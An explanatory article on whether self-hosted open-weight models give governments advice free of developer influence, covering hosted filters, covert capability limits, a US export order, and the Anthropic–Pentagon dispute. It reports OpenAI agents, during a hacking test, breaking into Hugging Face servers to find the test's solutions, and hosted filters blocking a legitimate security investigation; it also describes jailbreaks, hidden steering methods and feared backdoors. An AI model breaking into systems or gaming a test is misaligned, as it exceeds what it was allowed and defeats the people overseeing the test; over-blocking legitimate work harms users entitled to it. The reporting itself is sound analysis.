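# Self-hosted open-weight models as advisers independent of their developers

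## Open-weight models, self-hosting and what independence means

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run on their own machines and modify. The best known are large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large collections of text and write replies to questions or instructions. Governments and firms use LLMs to summarise evidence, draft papers and compare options, often through a service that the model's developer runs. A customer of that service depends on the developer, who could slant the advice, change the model or cut off access. Self-hosting means running one's own copy of a model on machines one controls, and it removes only part of this dependence. The government or firm that runs the copy is its operator.

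### How a model is made and served

A model's outputs depend on its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers it learned in training. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the model a large body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a program adjusts the weights step by step so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a decision guide for governments, puts the training text of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model, at 14.8 trillion tokens and its final training run at about $5.6 million. Such figures usually leave out the trial runs. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that all the computing behind a model is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run.

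Pre-training produces a model that continues text, and post-training turns it into one that answers questions. For this, the developer trains the model on instructions paired with good replies, pairs of replies in which a judge preferred one, and requests it should refuse. How the model treats a contested political question depends partly on these examples and partly on the mix of sources and languages in the pre-training data. The developer chooses both but can inspect the pre-training data only in samples.

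During training, the developer saves the weights to a file. Each saved version is a checkpoint, and a released model is a checkpoint that the developer decided to publish or sell. A checkpoint does not learn from the questions people ask it. Its weights change only if someone trains it again, so a file that a ministry stores today will hold the same numbers in ten years.

To serve a model, someone loads its weights onto computers with enough memory, usually racks of specialised chips, and runs software that answers questions token by token. Whoever runs those computers can read the questions, choose which checkpoint answers them, add standing instructions that the user never sees, and filter the replies. The developer or a cloud company runs the computers for a hosted model, and customers send it questions over a network, while an operator who self-hosts runs them itself.

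### Open-weight, fully open and closed models

Microsoft (2026), in an industry letter urging American support for open models, defines them as models "that anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". This overstates how much an operator can learn by inspecting a model. The operator can look at every weight in the file, but nobody can yet work out how the model will behave by reading the weights, as a patient reader could with the source code of an ordinary program.

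*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that a developer may publish: the weights, the training data and the pipeline, meaning the code and documentation for building the model. Closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini 3, come with none of them, and their weights stay with the developer or a few approved hosts. Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Large 3, come with only the weights. Fully open models come with all three. They include OLMo, from the American research institute Ai2, and Apertus, which Swiss public institutions built. Even these can be partly opaque, because developers often generate some of the training text with another model, which may be closed.

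Lu and colleagues point out that most downloadable models are open-weight only, so an operator who takes one gets the trained model without a full account of what went into its training. Even so, people often call all downloadable models "open source".

### Why a decision-maker wants an adviser its maker cannot steer

Lu and colleagues describe language models as determining how an issue is framed and which conclusions seem reasonable. They warn that a government relying on another party's model may unintentionally give up that role. They also worry that a vendor can raise its prices, alter the system's performance or suspend the service without warning.

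On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer instead of sorting customers by nationality, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* that Anthropic disagreed with the order and said the government's letter gave no detailed reason. Service resumed within three weeks, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls, according to Zafar (2026) in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*. The damage was limited because Anthropic's other models stayed available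 throughout. But Anthropic had not wanted to cut anyone off, so even a customer who trusts a developer completely is still exposed to the state that can give the developer orders.

Taiwan's concern was the content of models' answers. In 2023 its government began the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine (TAIDE), a $7.4 million project that further trained Meta's Llama models on Taiwanese government and media texts. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez 2024) reports that one aim was to offer an alternative to Chinese chatbots, which Chinese law requires to adhere to "core socialist" values. The same year Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, released a test version of a separate model. Asked "What is National Day?", it gave 1 October, which is China's national day, not Taiwan's. Its developers blamed unexpected uses and models' tendency to make things up, while Chavez thinks training data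 from China probably made the problem worse. A Taiwanese official using the model would have received the wrong answer even though nobody had tried to steer it.

A hypothetical case combines these worries. The finance ministry of a mid-sized country wants advice on how to tax AI companies, including the developer of the model it is consulting. It is also preparing its position in a trade dispute with the developer's home country. The developer has money at stake in the tax, and its home government has both an interest in the trade dispute and legal power over the developer. The ministry's questions are themselves sensitive, because a list of the concessions it has asked the model to cost would be valuable to the other side. The model may also favour one camp's arguments without anyone intending it, if most of the text about digital taxes in its training data came from that camp.

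Some decision-makers respond by consulting models from several developers. Lu and colleagues recommend spreading purchases across suppliers so that no single failure stops the work. Firms already do so, though perhaps more for price and quality than for independence. Thoughtworks' *Model sovereignty is not about owning the model* reports the consultancy's own finding that 78% of companies use two or more model families, and that the share using three or more rose from 36% to 59% between July and October 2025. A ministry can also compare the models' answers. If an American, a Chinese and a French model disagree about the effect of a tax, the official learns where the answer depends on who made the model. Agreement between them is less informative, because models from different developers may have learned from much the same material.

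### Training-time influence and later influence

According to Zingg and colleagues, the customer of a closed model has to trust that the service runs the model it advertises, that future updates won't change the model's behaviour, that the developer trained the model by a safe process, and that the developer put no malicious capability into it. The first two concern later influence, which is what the developer can do after the customer has begun to use the model, such as swapping or updating it, reading the customer's questions or ending access. The last two concern training-time influence, which covers the choice of data, the post-training examples and any hidden behaviour that went into the weights before release, on purpose or not.

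Self-hosting ends most of the developer's later influence over a model. The operator runs the checkpoint on its own machines, so the developer cannot quietly replace it. Zingg and colleagues note that nobody can take published weights back from a user who has the hardware to run them. In June 2026 a ministry running its own copy of an open-weight model would have kept its adviser. The developer still decides whether to publish a successor, and its licence may forbid certain uses.

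Any influence trained into a model remains after it is downloaded. If the model handles the trade dispute in the way its developer's home government would like, it will do so just as reliably on the ministry's own computers. An operator can make things worse by treating possession of the file as proof of independence and checking the advice less. The value of self-hosting to the finance ministry therefore depends on how much influence the developer put into the weights and whether the operator can find it or train it out.

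Choosing a fully open model helps with this only in part. With ordinary software, anyone can rebuild a program from the published code and check that the two copies match bit by bit. Zingg and colleagues argue that no practical equivalent exists for large models. Retraining costs too much for nearly everyone, and two training runs on the same data produce different weights, so a user cannot confirm that the published data produced the published model. The data are still useful to check. An official could search them for material on digital taxes, for example, but would have to trust the developer about the rest.

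### Five arrangements

A government or firm that wants a model as an adviser can get one in roughly five ways. The table shows who holds the controls in each. "Data" means the questions and documents the customer gives the model.

| Arrangement | Data | Weights | Updates | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted closed model | Pass to the developer or its cloud host, under contract | Developer's | Developer decides what changes and when | Developer can end it; its home government can order it to |
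| Closed model on the customer's own network | Stay inside the customer's network | Developer's property, in a copy on machines the customer controls or approves | Developer makes them; the contract settles how they arrive | Depends on the licence and on renewal |
| Open-weight model run unchanged | Operator's | Operator has a full copy; the developer set every number in it | Operator decides whether to install a new release; the developer decides whether there is one | Operator's, while it has the hardware |
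| Open-weight model trained further | Operator's | Operator has changed some or all of them, starting from the developer's | As above, but the operator must repeat its own training on each new release | Operator's, while it has the hardware |
| Model trained from scratch | Operator's | Operator's from the first step | Operator's, if it can keep the staff and chips | Operator's, while it has the hardware |

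Running a closed model on the customer's own network keeps questions from leaking and the version from changing unexpectedly, but the customer may not open up the model. Vendors sell such packages as "sovereign" AI. Chang (2026), in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors*, reported that researchers at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI judge that these offers give a country more control over location and jurisdiction but not over the underlying technology.

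An operator gains the most control by moving to an open-weight model, even one it leaves unchanged. Lu and colleagues have no separate category for this option. They divide approaches into buying (paying per use, or licensing a private copy), building (training from scratch, or tuning an open model) and hybrids, such as licensing a closed base model and doing the post-training in-house. They count tuning an open model as building because they define building as ownership and control of how the model develops, and they say that tuning leaves a government in full control of the adapted weights. The government does control the weight file, but it is much less clear that it controls what the weights encode, because most of that comes from the original developer's training.

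*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts 184 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China in June 2026. About 63 involve models. Of the 25 model projects that disclose a base model, 14 use Llama, while 21 projects train from scratch. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that training from scratch has become more common because governments fear being cut off from foreign providers, and that all the resulting models lag far behind the leading ones. They can still be good enough for a narrow job. The Swiss canton of Ticino tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the result did better than Meta's Llama Scout. Advice on a trade dispute is broader and harder than translation, so the capability that the finance ministry would give up by training its own model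 would matter more.

Some doubt that open weights reduce dependence at all. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns Europeans that adopting Chinese open-weight models uncritically would replace one dependency with another. An essay in Lawfare, an American journal of law and security, compares free Chinese weights to the subsidised telecoms equipment that China supplied to Ethiopia, which then needed years to regain its bargaining position. The comparison fits the surrounding chips, software and future releases better than the weights. Unlike a telephone network, which needs its supplier for parts and maintenance, downloaded weights keep working if the supplier disappears. But a government that only downloads models will depend on others for newer ones. Zingg and colleagues similarly divide sovereignty into control over existing systems, which open weights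 largely provide, and the capacity to develop new systems or obtain them without a one-sided dependency, which open weights mostly do not provide.

Singapore's SEA-LION project, meant to serve Southeast Asian languages, trained its first models from scratch in 2023, partly to gain the skill and partly because the licence of the first Llama model forbade commercial use. It switched to training open models further when Meta and others loosened their licences and the leading models outgrew what a government team could train.

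Figures from Lu and colleagues show how much of one of these later models, a version of Llama with 70 billion weights, came from Meta. Singapore's team added about 200 billion tokens of pre-training text to Meta's some 15 trillion, and used roughly 76,000 chip-hours, against more than 6 million for a Llama 3 model of the same size. By either count, the local contribution is a little over 1%. Share of text is a poor measure of influence, though, because the last stages of training change a model's behaviour far more per token than the first, and Singapore also did its own post-training. A ministry that followed the same route to get neutral advice on taxing AI companies would be relying on that small local contribution to correct any problems in the original model.

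## What a developer can change while it hosts the model

A developer that hosts a model can keep influencing the service at several points, most of them outside the model's weights. Self-hosting ends this influence. Suppose an official at the finance ministry asks a hosted model how much a tax on AI companies would raise. The question first passes through a filter. Software then selects the model that will answer and adds hidden standing instructions called the system prompt. The selected model computes a reply from its weights, another filter may check that reply, and the service stores a copy of the exchange. The developer can change any of these steps while the official keeps using the same web page and product name.

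Anthropic's two models of June 2026, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, show how much the steps surrounding a model matter. They have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes their testing and safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra filters, and gave Mythos 5, with fewer filters, to a small number of vetted partners. Mythos 5 was far better at developing cyberattacks than Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks because its filters pass them to Opus 4.8.

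### Filters and the choice of model

Anthropic's filters, which it calls classifiers, are separate, smaller AI systems that stop the main model from answering requests they judge dangerous. When it launched Fable 5 on 9 June, Anthropic announced classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation (training another model on Fable's outputs). Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests instead. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously, so they catch some harmless questions and most questions about biology, and reported that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

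A customer would notice this rerouting because Anthropic chose to announce it. People who use Anthropic's apps see which model answered. By default, customers whose own programs send requests to the model get a refusal with a reason, and if they opt for automatic rerouting, the response records the switch. A developer could just as easily reroute questions without telling customers.

A developer can also tighten its filters after a customer has come to rely on a model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) described a new classifier that blocked one reported way around the company's safeguards in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. If the ministry's economists had been using Fable 5 to write a tax simulation in early June, some requests that worked then might have gone to the weaker model in July. According to *Claude Debuts Another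 Opus*, Anthropic checks every request to Claude Opus 5, a later model, with a probe that reads the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Opus 4.8 takes over exchanges flagged as cybersecurity risks, though less often than with Fable 5.

### Hidden instructions and altered weights

A system prompt can change a model's behaviour without new training. In tests before release, Anthropic found that its new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had. It largely fixed this by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat website, and left a fix in training for later models. A customer using the same weights outside claude.ai would presumably not have got the change. Few people would object to that change, but a developer could use the same method to make a model more cautious about, say, the revenue from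 digital taxes.

Fable 5's first system card contained a more troubling case. The programmer Willison (2026) quoted the passage the day after release. When Fable 5 detected requests about building leading AI models, such as designing the chips or the systems for training them, Anthropic's safeguards would make its help less effective, and the user would not see that this had happened. No other model would step in. Anthropic listed three methods:

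- Prompt modification changes the instructions that the model receives along with the question.
- Steering vectors are sets of numbers that the developer adds to the model's internal activations while it computes a reply, which pushes the reply towards or away from some behaviour.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, often extra ones that the developer can attach to the model for some requests and leave off for others.

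Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It said the limits were for safety, because it did not want to speed up other AI developers who might lack adequate safeguards. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, so the limits also served its commercial interest. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, called the practice appalling.

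Within two days, Anthropic apologised and made flagged requests fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. It explained, in a passage Willison also quoted, that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, whereas it could target invisible ones more narrowly and release them sooner. A developer in a hurry will have the same reason to use invisible safeguards in its next model.

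This is weak evidence that developers secretly slant policy advice, because Anthropic disclosed the limits itself, they covered a narrow technical subject, and public criticism ended them quickly. It is much better evidence that a developer can do so. Anthropic had the means to make a model less useful on a chosen subject, for a tiny share of requests, without affecting its other work. All three methods would work equally well on questions about taxing AI companies. Critics learned of the limits by reading a 319-page document, and they would not have had that source if the developer had disclosed nothing.

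A customer can look for silent changes by sending a fixed set of test questions every week and comparing the answers. Hosted models usually choose words partly at random, so the customer has to ask each question many times to tell a change from ordinary variation. The questions must also cover the affected subject. On Anthropic's estimate, 1,000 requests drawn at random from all Fable 5 traffic would have had about a 26% chance of including any that the hidden limits affected. A ministry that suspects a particular slant can write its test questions about that subject. But if the developer had weakened those answers from the first day, the weekly comparisons would show no change.

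Programmers can more easily notice when a hosted model gets worse, because bad code tends to fail. Goldman reported that earlier in 2026 programmers complained that Anthropic had quietly changed Claude Code, its programming tool, and made it worse. An official who reads a slightly weaker case for a digital tax gets no such signal.

### Checked replies and stored questions

Anthropic's classifiers also check the model's output for harmful material and can block it. A customer will usually notice a missing reply, but would be much less likely to notice if a filter removed one of the options from a reply and let the rest through. Such a filter is technically no harder to build.

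The stored copy matters most to a ministry in a trade dispute. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, including traffic sent through other companies' cloud services. Some business customers have contracts under which the developer stores nothing, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) rules this out for these two models. Anthropic has a sensible reason for wanting the data, which is to detect attacks that only show up across many requests. It promises not to train on the data, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

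The ministry still cannot check who has read its questions, because Anthropic also keeps the record of access. A court or security agency with power over the developer may be able to demand whatever the developer holds. If the ministry had been using an earlier model under a no-storage contract, it would have to give up that protection to get the better model.

### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

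In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face, the platform on which developers share open-weight models and datasets. OpenAI later explained that it had been testing how well its models could hack, and that the models had searched Hugging Face's servers for the test's solutions.

Hugging Face did not know this when it began investigating. According to its own *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its security team wanted to use AI models to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. The team first tried leading hosted models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. This meant sending them large numbers of real attack commands, and the hosts' filters blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker.

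The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on its own machines, and finished in hours work that would normally have taken days. The log contained stolen passwords and access keys, and none of them left Hugging Face's systems. The company now advises others to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before they need one.

Hugging Face's business rests on open models, so it had reason to publicise this. But OpenAI, which had little to gain from confirming it, wrote that Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with its own open-source models when the two teams made contact. Hugging Face added that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. The same filters would have hindered a real attacker who used those models, but here they hindered a legitimate customer during an emergency. A finance ministry is less likely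 to trip a cybersecurity filter, though its central bank might during an attack on the payment system.

GLM-5.2's Chinese origin mattered little here because the model's reading of the attack log could be checked against the team's own servers, and nobody in Beijing had an obvious interest in the answer. Its origin would matter a great deal for advice on a trade dispute with China.

### How the US government switched off Fable 5

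The order suspending Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached Anthropic in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch. Until further notice, the company needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times (2026) quoted the passage from Bloomberg, which had obtained the letter. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

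Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed the directive was prompted by a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. It later explained that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic wanted access to Fable 5 restored, so its tests are not neutral evidence. It also reported that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had tried the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

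The letter's legal basis is open to doubt. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), Commerce relied on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule that lets it notify a company that a particular export needs a licence. The rule concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered every foreigner. Treating a hosted model's reply as an export is also a considerable stretch, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The user never receives the weights or the code, and US regulators have classed cloud computing as a service outside these controls.

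Commerce could answer that foreigners might use the replies for distillation and so gradually extract the technology. But the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable form as an export, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. On 18 June members of Congress asked Commerce to explain its authority in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). A legal technology company sued on 23 June. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July a senior Commerce official told a House committee that no other department had reviewed the order and that the law had not required such a review.

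None of this helped customers in June. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. In a letter described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick credited Anthropic with having addressed the risks. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

Anthropic had by then trained its new classifier and made commitments to the government, including earlier access for officials to test important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. He may have meant only the cybersecurity filter, the only technical change Anthropic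 described. Even so, a ministry abroad got back a service whose safeguards Anthropic had revised with the US government, and the ministry could not check whether anything else had changed.

A developer with good identity checks would have kept its American customers and cut off the rest, and a foreign finance ministry would have been among the order's targets. The intervention extended beyond Anthropic. DW reported that OpenAI was also asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

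According to Harvard Law Review, access to a model's weights, unlike access to a hosted model, probably counts as a release of technology. A government may therefore have firmer legal grounds for stopping a developer from giving weights to foreigners than it had for switching off Fable 5. The export rules exempt software that is already widely available, which might protect published weights, but an order issued before publication would leave operators with the models they already had.

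### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

Developers can also end access for reasons of their own. Cursor is a programming tool that lets its users choose among models from several developers. In June 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, agreed to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion, and completed the purchase in August. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would end the contract that supplied Cursor with OpenAI models, with a proposed cutoff of 12 November. OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before.

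Cursor itself was not accused of anything. Shah and Kalia reported that its contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after a change of owner. According to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, 76 days, but warned that Cursor would get no new models during that time.

OpenAI did not go through with the cutoff. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new cutoff date, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) describes stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs, but neither company disclosed the financial terms and OpenAI has not explained the reversal.

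Contracts therefore help. Cursor had eleven weeks to find replacements, while Anthropic's customers had none, because Anthropic's promises to them could not bind the US government. A ministry can negotiate a long notice period and a change-of-ownership clause. Negotiating which uses the developer permits, the issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, will be harder.

### What self-hosting removes, and the conditions

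An operator that runs its own copy takes over each step the developer controlled, but some of the developer's choices come with the download.

| Step | What self-hosting removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The developer's classifiers | Refusals that the developer trained into the model |
| Choice of model | Rerouting to a different model | Mistakes by the operator, such as loading the wrong file |
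| System prompt | Instructions that the operator cannot see | Any default instructions in the download, which the operator can read and replace |
| Weights | Changes after the download | Everything the developer put there in training |
| Output filter | The developer's checks on replies | The model's own trained habits of caution or omission |
| Stored log | The developer's copy of the questions | The operator's own logs, which it must protect |
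| Access | Shutdown by the developer or its government | Dependence on others for newer models |

This holds only if the copy runs on machines the operator controls. Many cloud companies host open-weight models, and if a ministry rents GLM-5.2 from one of them, that company controls the filters, the system prompt and the log instead of Z.ai. The ministry can at least switch to another host of the same model, which nobody can do with Fable 5 when Anthropic withdraws it.

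The operator also has to block outgoing connections. The weights are only numbers and cannot send data, but the programs around them can. Software for running models may report usage statistics or check for updates. A web search tool reveals more. If the model looks up "retaliation against digital services tax" for the ministry, the search company learns what the ministry is considering. The safest arrangement is an air-gapped network, which has no internet connection, with documents copied in by hand, but this makes the adviser less useful on current events. A ministry might reasonably compromise by allowing searches for routine work and forbidding them for the trade dispute.

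A model's download can contain program code as well as weights, and some software fetches and runs that code automatically when it loads the model. Whoever controls the online copy can then change what runs on the operator's machines long after the operator chose the model. The attack on Hugging Face began similarly, when a malicious dataset exploited a feature that ran code supplied with datasets. An operator can avoid most of this danger by turning off automatic code loading, storing the weights in a file format that holds only numbers, and having someone read any code the model needs.

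Finally, the operator should pin the checkpoint, which means fixing the exact version its systems load. A program that loads a model by name may fetch the developer's latest version, which would again let the developer change the model without the operator knowing. The operator can prevent this by keeping its own copy of the file and recording its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if any part of the file does. Its programs then check the hash each time they load the model.

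The operator also needs to keep the software that runs the model unchanged, since a different system prompt or a more compressed version of the weights can change the answers. It gives up improvements and corrections while the version is pinned, but it can ask exactly the same model last year's question about the digital tax. If the answer has changed by more than chance would explain, the cause is on the operator's own side.

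## A closed model on the customer's own network: Anthropic and the Pentagon

A customer can get some of the same protection without open weights if the developer installs a closed model on a network that the developer cannot reach. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude this way for nearly a year when a dispute broke out between them in early 2026. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic could switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. Anthropic could not do either, and in one of the two lawsuits that followed, the government later stopped defending the claim that it could. In the other lawsuit, an appeals court still sided with the Pentagon because of what Anthropic had trained into the model before delivering it.

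### How Claude ran on the Pentagon's networks

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, which are separate from the public internet. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a family of models that Anthropic makes for national-security customers.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the arrangement, using facts that neither side disputed. Anthropic supplies a model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors and has no role in running it after that. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new model before anyone relies on it. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with other models and human answers. Anthropic responds to their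 feedback but does not run or supervise the tests, and it cannot see what the military later asks the model.

Claude Gov also lacks the filters that can block requests to the commercial version of Claude. It has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor cannot block or change a reply, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

Anthropic still restricted its model through the model's training and through a usage policy, a set of contract terms that ruled out certain uses. The policy for the Pentagon was looser than the commercial one and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract, because it could not see how the military used the model.

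This caused little trouble at first. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* says that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass surveillance of Americans would violate their fundamental rights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had also told the Pentagon by email that AI enables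 kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon thought that letting a supplier rule out lawful uses would give the supplier a veto over military decisions.

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

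Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic received the formal notices, which relied on two different laws, on 4 March. The same day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official handling the negotiations, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on contract wording.

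They did not agree. The Pentagon cancelled the $200 million contract and OpenAI made its own deal to supply the military, Newsday reported. On 9 March Anthropic sued over one law in a federal court in California and over the other in the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington.

### The feared kill switch

Michael had set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt that the military had crossed its red lines. He also warned that Claude might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be running a black box that could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

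Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, replied in a sworn declaration that a deployed Claude model is static, so it does not change or degrade by itself. He said Anthropic cannot access the model, alter it or shut it down. He added that Anthropic cannot update it like ordinary software and has to train a new model, which replaces the old one only after the Pentagon has tested and approved it.

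The point about updates is a little too simple, since a developer can also adjust an existing model with some further training. This doesn't affect the Pentagon's security, because someone on the government's side would still have to install the adjusted weights as a new file.

Anthropic had an interest in giving this account, but the government was well placed to contradict it. The Pentagon and its contractors ran the systems, and the Pentagon had audited its Anthropic software for malicious changes. The government offered no evidence of a back door or tampering. By the time both sides asked the California court for a final judgment, its lawyers no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use, a concession that is better evidence than the declaration.

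Michael also complained that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, swore that the company never sought such a role. She added that it had offered contract wording, quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW 6*, that disclaimed any right to veto lawful decisions. Both accounts could be true, because a commander who has to phone a supplier for an exception depends on the supplier even if the contract disclaims a veto. But that dependence would have been legal rather than technical, since Claude would have kept running even if nobody had answered the phone.

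### The California ruling

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for public criticism of the government, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation did not fit Section 3252, the law it relied on. That law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that it is aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms.

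The government had changed its argument by then. Its lawyers claimed that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivering it, to make it reflect the company's moral and policy judgments. They conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model, since all of them are black boxes, but argued that Anthropic, unlike other developers, had lost the Pentagon's trust.

Lin answered that the Pentagon had never given a concrete reason to expect sabotage. The Pentagon tested each model on the kinds of task it was meant for and decided when to install the next one. She also cited Michael's friendly email and the government's continuing talks with Anthropic about using its Mythos model as signs that officials did not really see the company as a saboteur.

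Of these arguments, the one about testing is the weakest guide for other customers. Lin accepted it because the government offered no evidence that its tests would miss a planted weakness. Nobody had to show that the tests would catch one, and catching one is much harder than finding that a model refuses too much or gives wrong answers.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful military uses. He was writing for the America First Policy Institute and had filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case. That uncertainty is a real problem, but Lin left the Pentagon free to solve it by buying from another supplier. She objected to much wider measures, such as forbidding defence contractors to deal with Anthropic even on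 work unrelated to the military.

### The appeals court's view of training

The D.C. Circuit had been less receptive to Anthropic from the start, declining in April to suspend the other designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a fairly contained financial risk to one company against having a court manage how the Pentagon gets AI during an active military conflict.

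At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model would still be unpredictable, even setting aside the question of a kill switch. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* also quotes him as telling Anthropic's lawyer that it hardly mattered whether the court considered the current Claude or the one the Pentagon would need three months later, because AI would be totally different by then. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said there was a real prospect of new red lines.

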